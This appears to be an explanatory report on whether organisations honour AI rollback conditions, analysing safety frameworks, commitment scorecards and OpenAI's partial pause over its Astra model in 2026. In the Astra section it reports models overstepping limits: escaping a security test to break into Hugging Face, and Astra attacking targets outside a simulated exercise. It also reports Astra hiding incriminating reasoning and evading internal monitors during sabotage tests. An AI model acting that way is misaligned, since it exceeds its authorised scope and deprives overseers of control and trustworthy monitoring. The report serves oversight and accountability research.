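# Whether organisations honour the rollback conditions they set for AI deployments

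## What a rollback condition is and where organisations write them down

A rollback condition is an advance statement that an organisation will stop, restrict or withdraw an AI system if a specified event occurs. Companies that build AI models put rollback conditions in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards and what happens if those safeguards are missing. Government agencies put them in conditional approvals, which let a system run only while it meets stated requirements. A hospital or bank that buys an AI product can write one into its own procedures. In each case, the organisation decides on its response before it knows whether the event will happen, who will be in charge if it does, or how much the organisation will depend on the system by then.

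In a hypothetical example, a hospital installs an AI triage tool, software that reads the notes on arriving patients and ranks them by urgency. The directors adopt a rule that the hospital will suspend the tool if it misses more than 5% of urgent cases in any 30 days. The staff will need much more than this to apply the rule.

The trigger is the event that sets off the rule, here a miss rate above 5%. To measure that rate, someone has to establish which patients were urgent, and often that becomes clear only days later, after a doctor has examined them. Suppose 200 urgent patients arrive in 30 days. With ten misses the rate is exactly 5% and the tool stays on, but an eleventh raises it to 5.5% and the tool must be switched off. If reviewers check only half the files, or decide that a patient who worsened in the waiting room was not urgent on arrival, they may never count the eleventh miss.

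The consequence is suspension, but the directors have not said whether it covers the whole hospital, how soon it follows, what would end it or who decides. If the decision belongs to a committee that meets every quarter rather than to a medical director on duty, the tool can't be switched off the same night. The directors might also add an escape clause, which lets an organisation relax its own condition in stated circumstances. For example, the tool could stay on during a mass-casualty emergency when nobody is free to sort patients by hand. The last element is the procedure for changing the text. The condition is ineffective if the medical director can raise the limit from 5% to 8% on the afternoon the eleventh miss arrives.

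An organisation can stop an AI system by refusing to release it, pausing its development so that it does not get more capable, or withdrawing it once people already use it. The invented hospital promises withdrawal, while AI developers' frameworks deal mostly with refusing release and pausing development.

### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, had advised on the text. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea and listed five components of a good policy: limits, protections,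 evaluation, response and accountability.

Most of these match parts of the hospital's rule: limits are the triggers, evaluation is the measurement, response is the consequence, and accountability includes the procedure for changing the text. Protections have no counterpart in the hospital's rule, which is triggered by bad performance. A developer's condition is triggered only when a model becomes capable of something dangerous and the developer lacks the protections to contain it, so the model goes ahead if the protections are ready.

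OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) described as a living document. The framework graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) quotes its rule that OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

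The idea spread beyond the companies that started it in May 2024, when sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

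In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union and treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for that document.

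None of the early texts is still in force as first written. Anthropic (2026) listed eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 that removed the original pause commitment. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that version by August 2026.

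### Thresholds, safeguards and levels

All these documents use two terms. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A safeguard standard is the set of protections the developer must then have in place.

The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example of a threshold, which it calls a tripwire: the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In this example, a developer whose model can do this may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model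 refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Anthropic arranged its thresholds and standards into ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI's second framework has two levels, High and Critical, which apply separately to biological and chemical weapons, to cyberattacks, and to AI that speeds up AI research.

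| Level | What the model can do | What the developer undertook |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 (Anthropic, 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous ability, such as weapons information too unreliable to be of practical use | Basic security; regular tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2023) | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to extract catastrophic help |
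| High (OpenAI, 2025) | Makes a known route to severe harm significantly easier, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical (OpenAI, 2025) | Opens a new route to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Safeguards during development; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what they are |

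The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both companies had in mind harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's lowest level, ASL-1, is for systems as harmless as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model of 2023, at ASL-2. It left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before training any ASL-3 model. Strictly, "ASL-3" names a set of safety measures, but people also say "an ASL-3 model" for a model that needs them. OpenAI's Critical level stayed hypothetical until September 2026, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the threshold for cybersecurity.

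Few of these triggers are as precise as the hospital's 5%. Anthropic set one at success on 50% of a list of tasks that test whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI's High threshold for AI research is more typical. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. No single test can establish that, so OpenAI treats test scores as indications and decides whether a model has reached the threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

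Testing also has to come early enough to detect a dangerous ability before the developer has finished training a model that has it. Anthropic tried to ensure this with a safety margin measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a given level of ability would have required without improvements in training methods. It aimed to set its tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin, and it undertook to test at every fourfold increase. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would then be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level at the next, which would trigger the warning in time. This works only if the margin really is sixfold, and nobody had a reliable way to measure it. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that in one area it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the margin, and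 had relied on observation and rough predictions.

### Models already in use

In 2023, Anthropic wrote down detailed steps to follow when a model reaches a test's threshold. If the safeguards for the next safety level are missing, training stops while staff assess how dangerous the model is. If the model is close to that level, training stays stopped until the safeguards exist. If it has already passed that level, the company locks down the weights and senior staff meet to decide whether to delete them. The steps are less strict once customers are involved.

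If a late discovery concerned a model already on sale, Anthropic would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risk. It would add safeguards only if it found a safety emergency, and then only the minimum needed for "responsible continued service to existing customers". It expected the safety margin to make withdrawing a model unnecessary in most cases. Even during a pause in training, its business partners would keep the models they had. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) told customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products, and compared the policy to the pre-market testing that car and aircraft makers do. Those industries also recall cars and ground aircraft after sale, but the policy largely lacks an equivalent.

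OpenAI's second framework is even vaguer about models in use. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, made a halt one option among several. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

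### Why set the condition in advance

People in the field call promises of this kind if-then commitments: if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. One reason to make them early is that people can agree on them while disagreeing about how soon AI will become dangerous, or whether it will at all. The Carnegie Endowment primer counts this among their main attractions. People who expect dangerous AI within a year get protections soon, while those who think the danger is remote or imaginary expect to have to do only some testing, because they think the condition will never be met.

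The other hope was that a condition would force developers to prepare. A developer that may not release its next model without certain safeguards has a commercial reason to start building them before the model exists. Some evidence suggests this happened. Anthropic reported, in a statement that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to speed up hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. This is the company's own account, but it describes a condition prompting preparation well before any threshold was reached.

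An early condition is also supposed to bind later decisions. By the time a threshold is crossed, the model is finished, the money is spent and a rival may be about to launch, so the people in charge have strong reasons to judge the danger tolerable. A rule they adopted publicly beforehand makes that harder. METR wanted adoption of a policy to be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger, though it expected that voluntary commitments alone would not be enough. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

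A company may prepare to meet a rollback condition that it could legally drop next month, for example by hiring security engineers, because falling short of a published goal is embarrassing. But the condition binds the company only if it is still there, in substance, when it becomes hard to follow. The companies wrote these conditions for systems that nobody had built, so some of the thresholds were bound to be wrong. Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" and said at the outset that it would make corrections.

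It matters a great deal who can change these conditions. Under Anthropic's first policy, the board of directors had to approve any change, after consultation with a separate body of trustees, and the change had to appear in the public document before it took effect. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on releases. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. Proposed changes to the framework follow the same process, so the executive who decides whether a model meets a condition also decides, subject to the board, whether to rewrite that condition.

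## What counts as honouring a condition

An organisation honours a rollback condition if it measures for the trigger on time, declares the trigger when the evidence shows that it has occurred, and carries out the full consequence under the text in force at the time. A failure to measure is harder for outsiders to detect than an open refusal to act. For example, the public can object if a hospital counts eleven misses by its triage tool and announces that the tool will stay on, but a hospital that never counts misses looks from outside just like one whose tool works well.

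### Measuring, declaring and acting

To honour a condition, an organisation has to measure on time and well enough to detect the trigger. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes small lapses of both kinds. In its first compliance review, the company found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. In some other evaluations, it might have got slightly better results from the model by using standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best.

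Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were still far from the thresholds, and it had used the three days to improve the evaluations. At that distance a three-day delay is harmless, though on a strict reading it fails the measurement test. Weak evaluations are potentially a more serious fault, since an evaluation that doesn't reveal what a model can do may miss a trigger even if staff run it on time. Anthropic concluded, among other lessons, that its policy needed more flexibility. Under a more flexible schedule, the same delay might not count as a lapse.

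Declaring that a condition has been triggered is harder when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Suppose the hospital's reviewers agree on nine misses among 200 urgent patients but disagree about two more. The miss rate is 4.5% if neither counts and 5.5% if both do, and the directors' rule doesn't cover doubtful cases. AI developers had the same difficulty in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show a model had crossed a threshold.

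Whether such an announcement counts as declaring that the trigger has been met depends on the wording of the condition. If the condition applies unless the developer can rule the ability out, doubt is enough to trigger it and the consequence is due. If it applies only once a model has reached the threshold, the developer can fairly delay the consequence as long as it keeps testing and publishes the result.

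The organisation has to carry out the whole consequence on time and keep it in place until the text's requirements for ending it are met. "The text then in force" means the text on the day the trigger occurred, even if nobody declared it until later. Otherwise the hospital could raise its limit after the eleventh miss and report that the tool had stayed within the limit.

### Six outcomes

A rollback condition can end up in one of six ways.

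| Outcome | Definition | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | The organisation carries out the whole consequence under the text in force when the trigger occurred | Misses exceed 5% and the hospital suspends the tool everywhere |
| Partly enforced | The organisation carries out some of the consequence, or carries it out late | The hospital suspends the tool only at night |
| Waived | The organisation admits that the trigger occurred, openly grants an exception or extension, and leaves the text unchanged | The directors announce that the tool will stay on until the end of the flu season |
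| Reinterpreted | The organisation leaves the text unchanged but reads or measures it so that the condition does not apply | Reviewers stop counting patients who got worse in the waiting room |
| Revised | The organisation changes the text, so that the original consequence no longer follows | The directors raise the limit to 8% |
| Untested | As far as anyone knows, the trigger has not occurred | The miss rate stays at 3% |

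Only enforcement passes all three tests. A waiver fails the last one, because the organisation measures and declares the trigger but openly decides not to act on it. Using an escape clause also counts as a waiver if the organisation acknowledges relying on it. Reinterpretation usually fails the declaration test, because the organisation maintains that there is nothing to declare. An organisation that sees the trigger and silently continues also belongs under reinterpretation, since it behaves as though the condition did not apply.

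Lenders have long kept these categories apart. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments on conditions, and its Executive Board periodically reviews each loan programme. If a country misses a numerical target, the board may approve a waiver, but only if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss was small or temporary. Changing the target is a separate request. The title of the IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2024), a review of one such loan, lists both a waiver for a missed condition and a modification of conditions. A borrower needs the board's approval for either, whereas a developer that waives its own condition approves the waiver itself.

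Any change to a condition's text is a revision, but the outcome is "revised" only when the change releases the organisation from something it would otherwise have had to do. The edit therefore has to be material, which excludes corrected grammar and moved headings. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses or the consequence, and reports that 75% of traced changes to developers' frameworks weaken or remove a commitment. The event named in the old text also has to occur, whether before or after the edit. If it never does, the condition is untested, however often the organisation has rewritten it.

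### Hard cases

Suppose the triage tool misses 10 of 185 urgent patients in 30 days, or 5.4%, after missing 7 of 185 in each of the two previous 30-day periods. Over the whole 90 days it has missed 24 of 555, or 4.3%, which is under the limit.

If the directors now amend the rule to use a 90-day window and keep the tool on, they have revised the condition. If they keep the words "in any 30 days" but staff report the 90-day figure, the condition has been reinterpreted. If the directors concede that 5.4% is too high but let the tool run for another month while they collect more data, they have waived it. Patients are exposed to the same tool in all three cases, but outsiders can't learn the same amount from each. A waiver leaves an admission that the rate was too high, a revision leaves two versions of the rule to compare, and a reinterpretation may leave only the more reassuring 90-day figure.

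The longer window might well be the better rule. With so few patients, a tool whose true miss rate is 4% would show a rate above 5% in about one month in five by chance alone. But the directors could have worked that out when they wrote the rule, and they are changing it just when the change keeps the tool in use. If they had suspended the tool first and adopted the 90-day window for the future, the condition would count as enforced and the revision as an ordinary improvement.

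Now suppose that nobody ran the measurement. The outcome is untested, because nobody knows whether the trigger occurred, but the hospital has failed the measurement test and cannot claim to have honoured the condition. Anyone counting carefully would list such conditions separately from those that staff checked and found to be under the limit. If someone later goes through the files and finds 5.4%, the outcome becomes reinterpreted, because the hospital, by not looking, treated the condition as though it did not apply. When data are missing, the IMF can waive the applicability of a condition, but the waiver is valid only if the country accurately stated that the necessary information was unavailable. A hospital under a similar rule would have to admit openly that it had no figures.

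In the next case, the hospital measures 5.4%, declares it, and suspends the tool in one ward. This is partial enforcement. It might be sensible if nearly all the misses came from that ward, but the directors' promise to suspend the tool wasn't limited to the wards where it did badly. If they had written "in the affected wards", the same action would count as full enforcement. Partial measures are common enough to need their own category. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported a pause in some of the internal work on OpenAI's model Astra.

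Mistakes are harder to classify fairly. Suppose the directors agreed on a limit of 5% but published 0.5% by mistake, and the tool crosses the published limit in its first week. They announce the error and correct it. The outcome still counts as revised, because the published rule required suspension and the correction removed that requirement. The label leaves open whether the change was justified. To judge that, one would look for evidence from before the trigger, such as minutes of the meeting at which the directors chose 5%. Without such evidence, an honest correction and a convenient one look the same. Announcing the correction helps here too, because people who know about it can ask for the minutes.

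Finally, the hospital may suspend the tool for a reason it never wrote down, for example because the tool has begun to show one patient's notes in another patient's file. This is a rollback, and probably a good decision, but it doesn't count as honouring a condition, because the hospital had set none on privacy. Its condition on missed cases remains untested. Such suspensions show that an organisation can stop a system and is sometimes willing to. They are weak evidence about whether it would follow an earlier rule to stop a system if its managers wanted to continue.

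### Why "how often" depends on the denominator

Even with the outcomes defined, the question of how often organisations honour their conditions can have at least four answers for the same set of cases. In an invented set of 30 conditions, for example, 20 are untested. Of the other ten, organisations enforced four, partly enforced two, waived one, reinterpreted one, and revised two shortly before they would have applied.

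| Counted as honoured | Out of | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | The 10 conditions that faced a test | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Enforced or partly enforced | The same 10 | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Enforced or partly enforced | The same 10 without the 2 revised ones | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Enforced, partly enforced or untested | All 30 | 26 of 30, or 87% |

Each of these choices is defensible. The argument for dropping revised conditions is that no promise was in force when the event occurred. That is true of the text, but a company could then rewrite every condition a week before its trigger and keep a perfect record. Counting partial enforcement as success is reasonable if the missing part was minor, but misleading if the organisation left out the expensive part.

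The 87% is the least informative figure because most of it comes from conditions that were never tested. It still has some meaning, since a condition may go untested because the organisation worked hard to keep its system within the limit, or prepared safeguards early, as the first safety frameworks intended. But a condition also goes untested when its threshold is so remote that no system could reach it, and a count of untested conditions doesn't separate these cases. The 40% is the most relevant figure for what organisations do when a condition becomes burdensome, but it should be reported with the number of cases, since one more enforcement among ten would raise it to 50%.

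The count also depends on what a researcher treats as a single condition. If one of the four enforced conditions required the organisation to suspend a system, notify customers and commission a review, a researcher could list it as three conditions. Enforcement would then rise to six of twelve, or 50%, even though no organisation had acted differently. Zhu raises this problem about framework changes: splitting one commitment into three automatically increases the share of changes that a developer's summary appears to leave out, so Zhu recalculated the results with whole sections as the unit.

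Calculating the share of conditions that organisations honour also requires a list of all the conditions, including those nobody has had reason to report. The IMF's public database, MONA, covers every aspect of the conditions on its loans. For AI, researchers have to assemble the list from company documents. News reports aren't enough, because journalists cover dramatic pauses and broken promises but have little reason to cover a limit that a model stayed under.

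### Scoring the commitments to the White House

The most systematic attempt to check AI companies' conduct against their promises covers eight voluntary commitments to the White House, not rollback conditions. Sixteen companies signed the commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as red-teaming (testing models by attacking them), protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores every company on each.

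The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, it is hard to decide what a company must do to keep a promise to protect children.

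The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Scores varied even more by commitment than by company.

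| Commitment | Average score | Lowest to highest company |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 92% | 0% to 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 14% to 100% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 25% to 100% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 25% to 100% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 0% to 100% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% to 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 0% to 100% |
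| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 0% to 67% or 100% |

The two figures for weight security differ because Wang and colleagues list the data-analysis software company Palantir at 0% in their text and 100% in their tables. The average is 17%, as in their summary, if Palantir is at 0%, and 23% if it is at 100%. The overall average is 53% if all 30 indicators count equally and 49% if the eight commitments do.

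The top row is a real example of counting untested promises as honoured. Half of the sixteen companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark, and they received full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these companies met the indicators "vacuously". The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Including the companies with nothing to watermark therefore raises the average but doesn't change the ranking.

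A low score may mean that a company broke its word, or only that the researchers found no public evidence that it kept it, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. High scores also need caution, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for instance, earned the point on protecting children through a partnership with Thorn, although the way it encrypts messages on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. The scores are best read as a measure of how much relevant activity each company has shown in public. Read this way, they usefully show that every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, while only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

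The 30 indicators for the White House pledges provide little evidence about whether companies honour rollback conditions. Most of the pledges name no event that would require a company to stop, so the declaration test cannot be applied to them. They usually call for activities that a company can carry on alongside its business, such as red-teaming or funding safety research. None of the indicators concerns whether a company would halt, restrict or withdraw a model.

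Researchers have also scored the safety frameworks, which do contain rollback conditions, but they scored the text rather than whether companies follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 25% for its policy on putting development on hold when controls are inadequate, citing its repeated promise not to deploy such a model. The low score is fair, because Amazon could keep that promise and still go on developing the model, but it doesn't measure whether Amazon would keep the promise.

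Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report regularly on what they have done about each commitment. They praised a page on which Anthropic matched its promises to its actions, but did not endorse the company's view that the actions were enough. The current version of the page, *Voluntary Commitments*, updated in July 2026, gives an overview by area of work. A report on rollback conditions would also need to give the date of each measurement, the result, and what the company did next.

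A company can also score well on general pledges without keeping its promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three highest scores on the White House commitments, and Meta tied for fifth.

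## Thresholds crossed before release: when developers stopped or restricted a model

The fullest test so far of a developer's promise to stop began in August 2026, when OpenAI's evaluations suggested that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The company's safety framework required it to halt development of any model with that ability. OpenAI paused part of the work while it added controls, and released the model 27 days later. Whether it honoured the condition depends on how much work the halt covered and what was supposed to end it.

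### What the rule required

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level of cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

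The halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not built them. Another passage partly addresses this. If a model has reached the Critical level, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must have safeguards in place during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Together, the two passages seem to require OpenAI to stop all development while it writes the standard for safeguards, and to resume only with safeguards that meet it.

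However, the framework contains no Critical standard. Its appendix gives pages of sample safeguards for the High level and nothing comparable for Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra's results came in almost 16 months later. It therefore had to write the standard while development was supposed to be stopped.

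OpenAI also had to judge whether the new standard was good enough. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", an instruction that fits badly with a general halt.

### From the first warning to release

Most of the dates come from three OpenAI announcements published in 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Safety overview*. The others come from *Path to Astra*, which announced the Critical designation.

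| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability; began pausing internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that many workloads and its largest planned training run were still on hold; announced changes to the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
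| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions open only to a small group of testers |

OpenAI measured and declared the trigger well. It reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, published it the next day, and then kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of those flaws. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test found and used two previously unknown flaws.

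OpenAI's experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI applied the Critical label to Astra even though the evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra before release, saw it solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target within the budgets and conditions of the test. Because the Critical threshold is about hardened targets, a developer that wanted to avoid the label could have cited this result.

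### The case that OpenAI enforced the rule

OpenAI acted before it had to. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached it. It could have continued development as usual while it tested Astra over the next 25 days.

OpenAI also did delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration it planned to do so. OpenAI gave no original release date, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact delay. If the company had not planned to release Astra before 7 August, the trigger delayed the release by at most 27 days. The largest training run was on hold for at least ten days, from the announcement on 18 August until the restart. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for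 two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

During the delay, the company isolated programs that run code written by a model and arranged its networks so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and began requiring each model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use it for ordinary work.

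Monitoring probably took more resources than any other change. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it writes, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the model.

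OpenAI also limited what the released model would do. In a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other defences, such as automatic filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, still had to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI first offered help with advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to other customers later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

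These limits were not lifted soon after the launch. On 5 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a new product, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 about a company document from 18 November, still described Daybreak as a way to reserve stronger abilities for defenders and researchers whom OpenAI has vetted.

### The case that it did not

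The rule requires OpenAI to halt further development, with no exception for work that meets stricter security requirements. OpenAI made such an exception on the first day by pausing only the activities that did not meet them. On 18 August it reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, and that it was continuing smaller-scale training. Its four announcements between 7 August and 3 September describe work that OpenAI paused, slowed, delayed or held back, but none mentions the instruction to halt.

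Fortune described the obligation as a commitment to pause model development once a model reached the threshold, whereas Axios wrote that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's description is closer to the framework's text, although what happened more closely matched Axios's.

A sensible defence of the exception is that testing a model's defences and training it to refuse dangerous requests are also development, so a total halt would have stopped the work meant to make Astra safe. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which fits this explanation. But it could have written an exception for safety work into the framework in 2025. Instead, it promised to halt development and then halted only part of it, like the hospital that promised to suspend its triage tool but did so only in the ward with the most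 misses.

It is also unclear when the halt was supposed to end, because OpenAI has not published a dated document that it calls its Critical standard. If the list of controls in the 7 August announcement counts as specifying the standard, the halt was over within a day and OpenAI could continue any work that complied. If the standard is the set of requirements in place before the training run restarted, the halt ended by 28 August. If OpenAI specified the standard only on 1 September, when it described the safeguards for Critical models, it restarted the run four days too early. The framework provides no way to choose between these dates.

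OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were sufficient, at a time when outsiders were asking who inside the company made such judgments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Some of the evidence about the safeguards is also mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responds that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model that is better at hiding its reasoning might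 also produce fewer flags, so the comparison doesn't fully settle whether Astra misbehaves less.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined Astra before release in simulated hacking exercises with the cyber filters switched off. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often remarked that the setting might be a simulation, so it is unclear how it would act in a real one. Still, the results show why OpenAI didn't want to rely on the model's good behaviour alone.

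### Why the outcome is partial enforcement

OpenAI carried out only part of the stated consequence, so its response is best described as partial enforcement. It would count as full enforcement only if "further development" meant "development that does not meet our new controls", and the text does not limit the phrase that way.

OpenAI acknowledged that Astra came under the framework's highest level and accepted disadvantages as a result. This weakens the case that it reinterpreted the rule, though one could argue that it did, since it kept the wording but acted as though it required something milder. OpenAI also did not announce a waiver. In its announcements about Astra, it did not invoke the framework's clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

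The written rule's contribution to the delay is harder to establish. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed this. Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference earlier in the week of the Astra announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. The US government was also working out how to evaluate models before release. OpenAI therefore had several reasons to be careful in August, and some of them would have existed without any framework.

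A few measures are easier to trace to the threshold. On 7 August, because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluations, to every use of the model with tools. It also applied its strictest security level to all work involving Astra and paused any that did not comply. The threshold at least determined which model faced the strictest measures, even if other events made OpenAI more willing to impose them.

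### A more capable model within days

OpenAI later disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, the same day it restarted the large training run, and that the model was outperforming all earlier ones on its benchmarks. On 1 September the company set the model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The work finished on 5 September, eight days after training began. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents working together.

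This schedule casts doubt on how much a short pause achieves. If a developer can surpass its best model with about a week of training, a pause of a few weeks barely slows the growth of dangerous abilities. Safety teams also have little time to study one model before they have to deal with a stronger one. The eight days probably exclude much of the earlier work the new model was built on, so creating such a model from nothing would take longer. Even so, OpenAI was training Astra's successor before it had released Astra.

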